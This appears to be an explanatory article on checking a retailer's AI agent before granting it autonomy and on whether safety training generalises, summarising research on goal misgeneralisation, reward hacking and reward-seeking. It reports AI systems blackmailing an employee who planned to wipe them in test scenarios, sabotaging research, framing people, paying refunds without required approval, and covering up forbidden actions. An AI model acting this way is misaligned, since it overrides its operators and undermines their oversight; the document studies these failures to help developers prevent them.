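These numbers are only examples, and a hospital would need stricter ones. At the proposal stage, the retailer should count the agent's original proposals, including those that staff corrected, because the corrected results would make the agent look better than it is. Reversible actions come first because a mistake does little harm if someone notices it in time. But an action that the shop can technically undo, such as sending an email to the wrong customer, may still do lasting harm.

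Operators should also be able to reduce an agent's permissions. Princeton University recommends retesting agents at regular intervals, because a model update can make them less reliable even when accuracy improves. A new returns policy or payment tool is another reason to move the agent back a stage, since the earlier trials didn't cover it.

### The cost of caution

Reviews and refusals also cost money. Suppose a review costs $3, a wrong return costs $60, and reviewers catch every error. If the agent's chance of success is c, acting without a review costs (1 − c) × $60 on average, so the agent should act alone only when c is above 95%.

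For 1,000 returns with a 10% error rate, the total cost depends on whether the agent's confidence is informative:

| Policy | Reviews | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 100 | $6,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $3,000 |
| Review the least confident 40%, which contain 80% of the errors | 400 | 20 | $2,400 |
| Review the least confident 40%, which contain 40% of the errors | 400 | 60 | $4,800 |

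Reviewing only low-confidence returns is the cheapest policy if they include most of the agent's errors. If the agent's confidence predicts errors no better than chance, as may happen in a new category, this policy costs more than reviewing everything. The retailer should therefore review every return at first and use the results to check how well the agent's confidence predicts its errors.

Making a model more sceptical doesn't necessarily help it tell successful work from failures. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs before estimating success, the cost of an assessment rose from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about as much for successful work as for failures, so its estimates separated the two no better than before, and a fixed threshold would have sent more good work to reviewers. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failures,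 although those differences could be due to chance.

At these costs, reviewing every return saves money as long as the agent's error rate is above 5%. The retailer needs about 60 trials without an error to show that the rate is lower than that. If one mistake cost $3,000, the break-even rate would be 0.1%, and the retailer would need about 3,000 error-free trials before it stopped reviewing every return.

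## Whether trained safety behaviour carries over to new kinds of task

Most of the losses described so far are losses of ability, as when a shopping agent can't use the refund tool. An agent can also lose a restraint. It might use the tool well but pay a refund it should have referred to a manager. This can do more harm, because the agent is still competent enough to carry out the wrong action.

Testers need to count failures to do the task separately from failures to follow a safety rule, since an agent that can't do something may look as if it chose not to. Suppose an agent handles 100 trial returns that all need a manager's approval. It gets the refund tool to work in 20 of them, and in 10 of those 20 it pays without approval. Its violation rate is 10% across all the trials, but 50% in the trials where it could have broken the rule. If an update lets it work the tool in 90 of the returns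 and it still skips approval in half of those, the overall violation rate rises to 45%.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on this problem use simple video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that stayed competent in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

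The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent had already trained on a wide variety of layouts. This taught it to handle new obstacles but not to go for the coin. But when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level during training, and the agent could then find coins anywhere.

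A little variety in training doesn't always teach agents the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agents kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

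It is also hard to foresee which wrong goal an agent will learn. One of the agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze, 96 of them on one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object predicted which of two an agent would prefer in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

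After 3 million steps of training on a second object, the agents still valued features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned less about what was new in the second. If language models behave similarly, a restraint that developers add late may not displace a goal the model learned earlier. Results from agents in small mazes are only weak evidence of that.

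### Safety training in chat, tests with tools

A language model that learns to behave well in one setting may not behave well in another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat. But Claude 4 sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios where it had a goal and could act on its own. In one, the model learns from emails that an employee who plans to wipe it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail the employee.

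Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the misbehaviour came mainly from a gap in the safety training, though they also considered whether other parts of the training had encouraged it. They think that in situations the safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on its original training text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A large set of such stories, combined with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

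The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through a later round of RL. However, that round used environments meant to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't show whether the benefits would last through long training on coding or shopping.

### Practising the test and giving advice

A more obvious remedy is to train the model on cases like the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI didn't use those means. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in an ordinary chat. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

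| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, ordinary responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, responses with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

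The advice data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also did better than the others in an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. It also made the test less useful, because a low score no longer meant that the model behaved well elsewhere.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

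Changing the format to advice had little effect on its own. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit the constitution better, and without this final step the misbehaviour rate was 19%, compared with the original 22%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn why an action is right as well as which action to take. The responses in the dataset of cases similar to the test came from a different procedure, so the comparison between the two datasets isn't entirely fair. Rewriting both sets of responses in the same way would show how much the advice format itself contributes.

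### How often safety training carries over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

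The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found their best dataset after trying many variants, and several of the obvious ones had little effect. Their result shows that safety training can carry over to a different kind of task, but Lindsey's assessment is a better guide to what happens without such careful design.

Results from outside Anthropic vary too. OpenAI reported broad improvements after using RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in fields absent from its training and became harder to corrupt by prompting it to play a bad character. Other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that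 newer models had less room to improve.

The documents a model is trained on before safety training can also determine what it learns from that training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained models on documents about how they were meant to behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models could learn different values from identical examples if the earlier documents differed. As with the coin, the examples fit more than one goal, so a developer who checks only that a model behaves well on them can't tell which goal it has learned.

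### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

RL meant only to improve an agent's abilities can also change its goals. One concern is reward-seeking, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes from reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts on the conclusion. It may behave as intended because it concludes that a grader would probably notice cheating, but it might cheat where it expects no check.

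A trait can spread during RL even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In a simple form, for a trait that each attempt either shows or doesn't, a small update changes the trait's frequency q in proportion to

q × (1 − q) × (R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the average reward of attempts that show the trait and R₀ is the average of those that don't. In the paper's toy simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions still became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer. A trait that no action showed couldn't change, because q was zero.

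Restraint could disappear in the same way. Suppose an agent asks for approval in half of its attempts. Some of those attempts run out of time, so the attempts where it asks earn an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.7 for the rest. Training will then make the agent ask less often, even though no rule penalises asking.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

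An invented example shows why this could happen. Suppose an agent starts out 1,000 times as likely to rely on a habit that suits one environment as to reason about its reward. Both strategies work equally well there, and each update makes whatever worked 1% more likely relative to other strategies. After 1,000 updates in that environment alone, the habit is still 1,000 times as likely. If the 1,000 updates are instead split evenly across ten environments, each environment's habit is reinforced by only 100 of them and grows by a factor of 2.7. Reasoning about reward is reinforced by all 1,000 and grows by a factor of about 21,000, which makes it nearly eight times as likely as the habit in each environment.

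The result depends on reward-seeking carrying over fully from one environment to the next. Xi and colleagues found that only about 8% of their larger model's improvement carried over to other environments. If reward-seeking carried over at the same rate, it would grow by a factor of only 5.5 in this example, and the local habit would still be almost 500 times as likely as reward-seeking. More capable models may carry strategies over much better, which would make the prediction more relevant to them.

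An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. When reward-seeking is rarer before training, the training has to be more varied for reward-seeking to become the dominant strategy.

### What researchers have measured

The effect of variety on reward-seeking is a theoretical prediction. Apollo Research reports that it verified its framework on several kinds of RL training, but a direct test of this prediction would have to compare models trained with the same amount of RL but different degrees of variety.

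There is some evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking. A model that acts to please its grader and one that acts to help its users normally behave alike, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made the two goals conflict in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that included no safety training, and trained each on synthetic documents stating that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's stated preference more often.

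vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on how its developers trained it. Both experiments compare earlier and later versions of a model, so they concern the amount of RL and leave the question of variety open.

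### Broad training as a remedy

More varied safety training has so far mostly improved models' safety behaviour in tests. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training. The tools were never useful for the user's request, but the model's behaviour in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved faster than with the plain chats. The gain was small, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward in environments that encourage it.

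Even if the theory is right, training on varied environments should strengthen other habits besides reward-seeking, such as reading a tool's description and doing what the user asked, because these also work in nearly every environment. Which habit becomes strongest depends partly on the rewards. Doing the job earns as much reward as aiming for a high score when the automatic test is accurate, but less when the agent can fool the test. Mao and colleagues repaired faulty environments to improve an agent's abilities, and those repairs could also reduce the extra reward that an agent gets from reward-seeking.

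The CoinRun results suggest adding tasks in which the intended goal and its likely substitute lead to different actions, and rewarding the intended goal. This is harder when the substitute is reward-seeking, because an agent that expects the grader to punish cheating can pass every such task by working out what the grader rewards. The method of Højmark and colleagues is useful because it changes what the model believes about the grader.

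Developers also have to decide how much a safety test should differ from the training. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design barely tests what the network has learned. A harder test would be a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table. The essay argues that training a model as a chatbot and hoping it will behave well when it runs the world requires a leap like the one to the wooden fork.

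A developer can measure whether restraint carries over across smaller changes in the kind of task by leaving whole task categories out of the safety training and testing the agent on them, as researchers already do for ability. For the retailer's agent, the safety training might cover purchases and account changes but not returns. The trials on returns should then include refunds that need approval, and the test software should let the agent pay them without approval. The software should block such payments in real use, but blocking them in the trial would hide whether the agent had kept its restraint.
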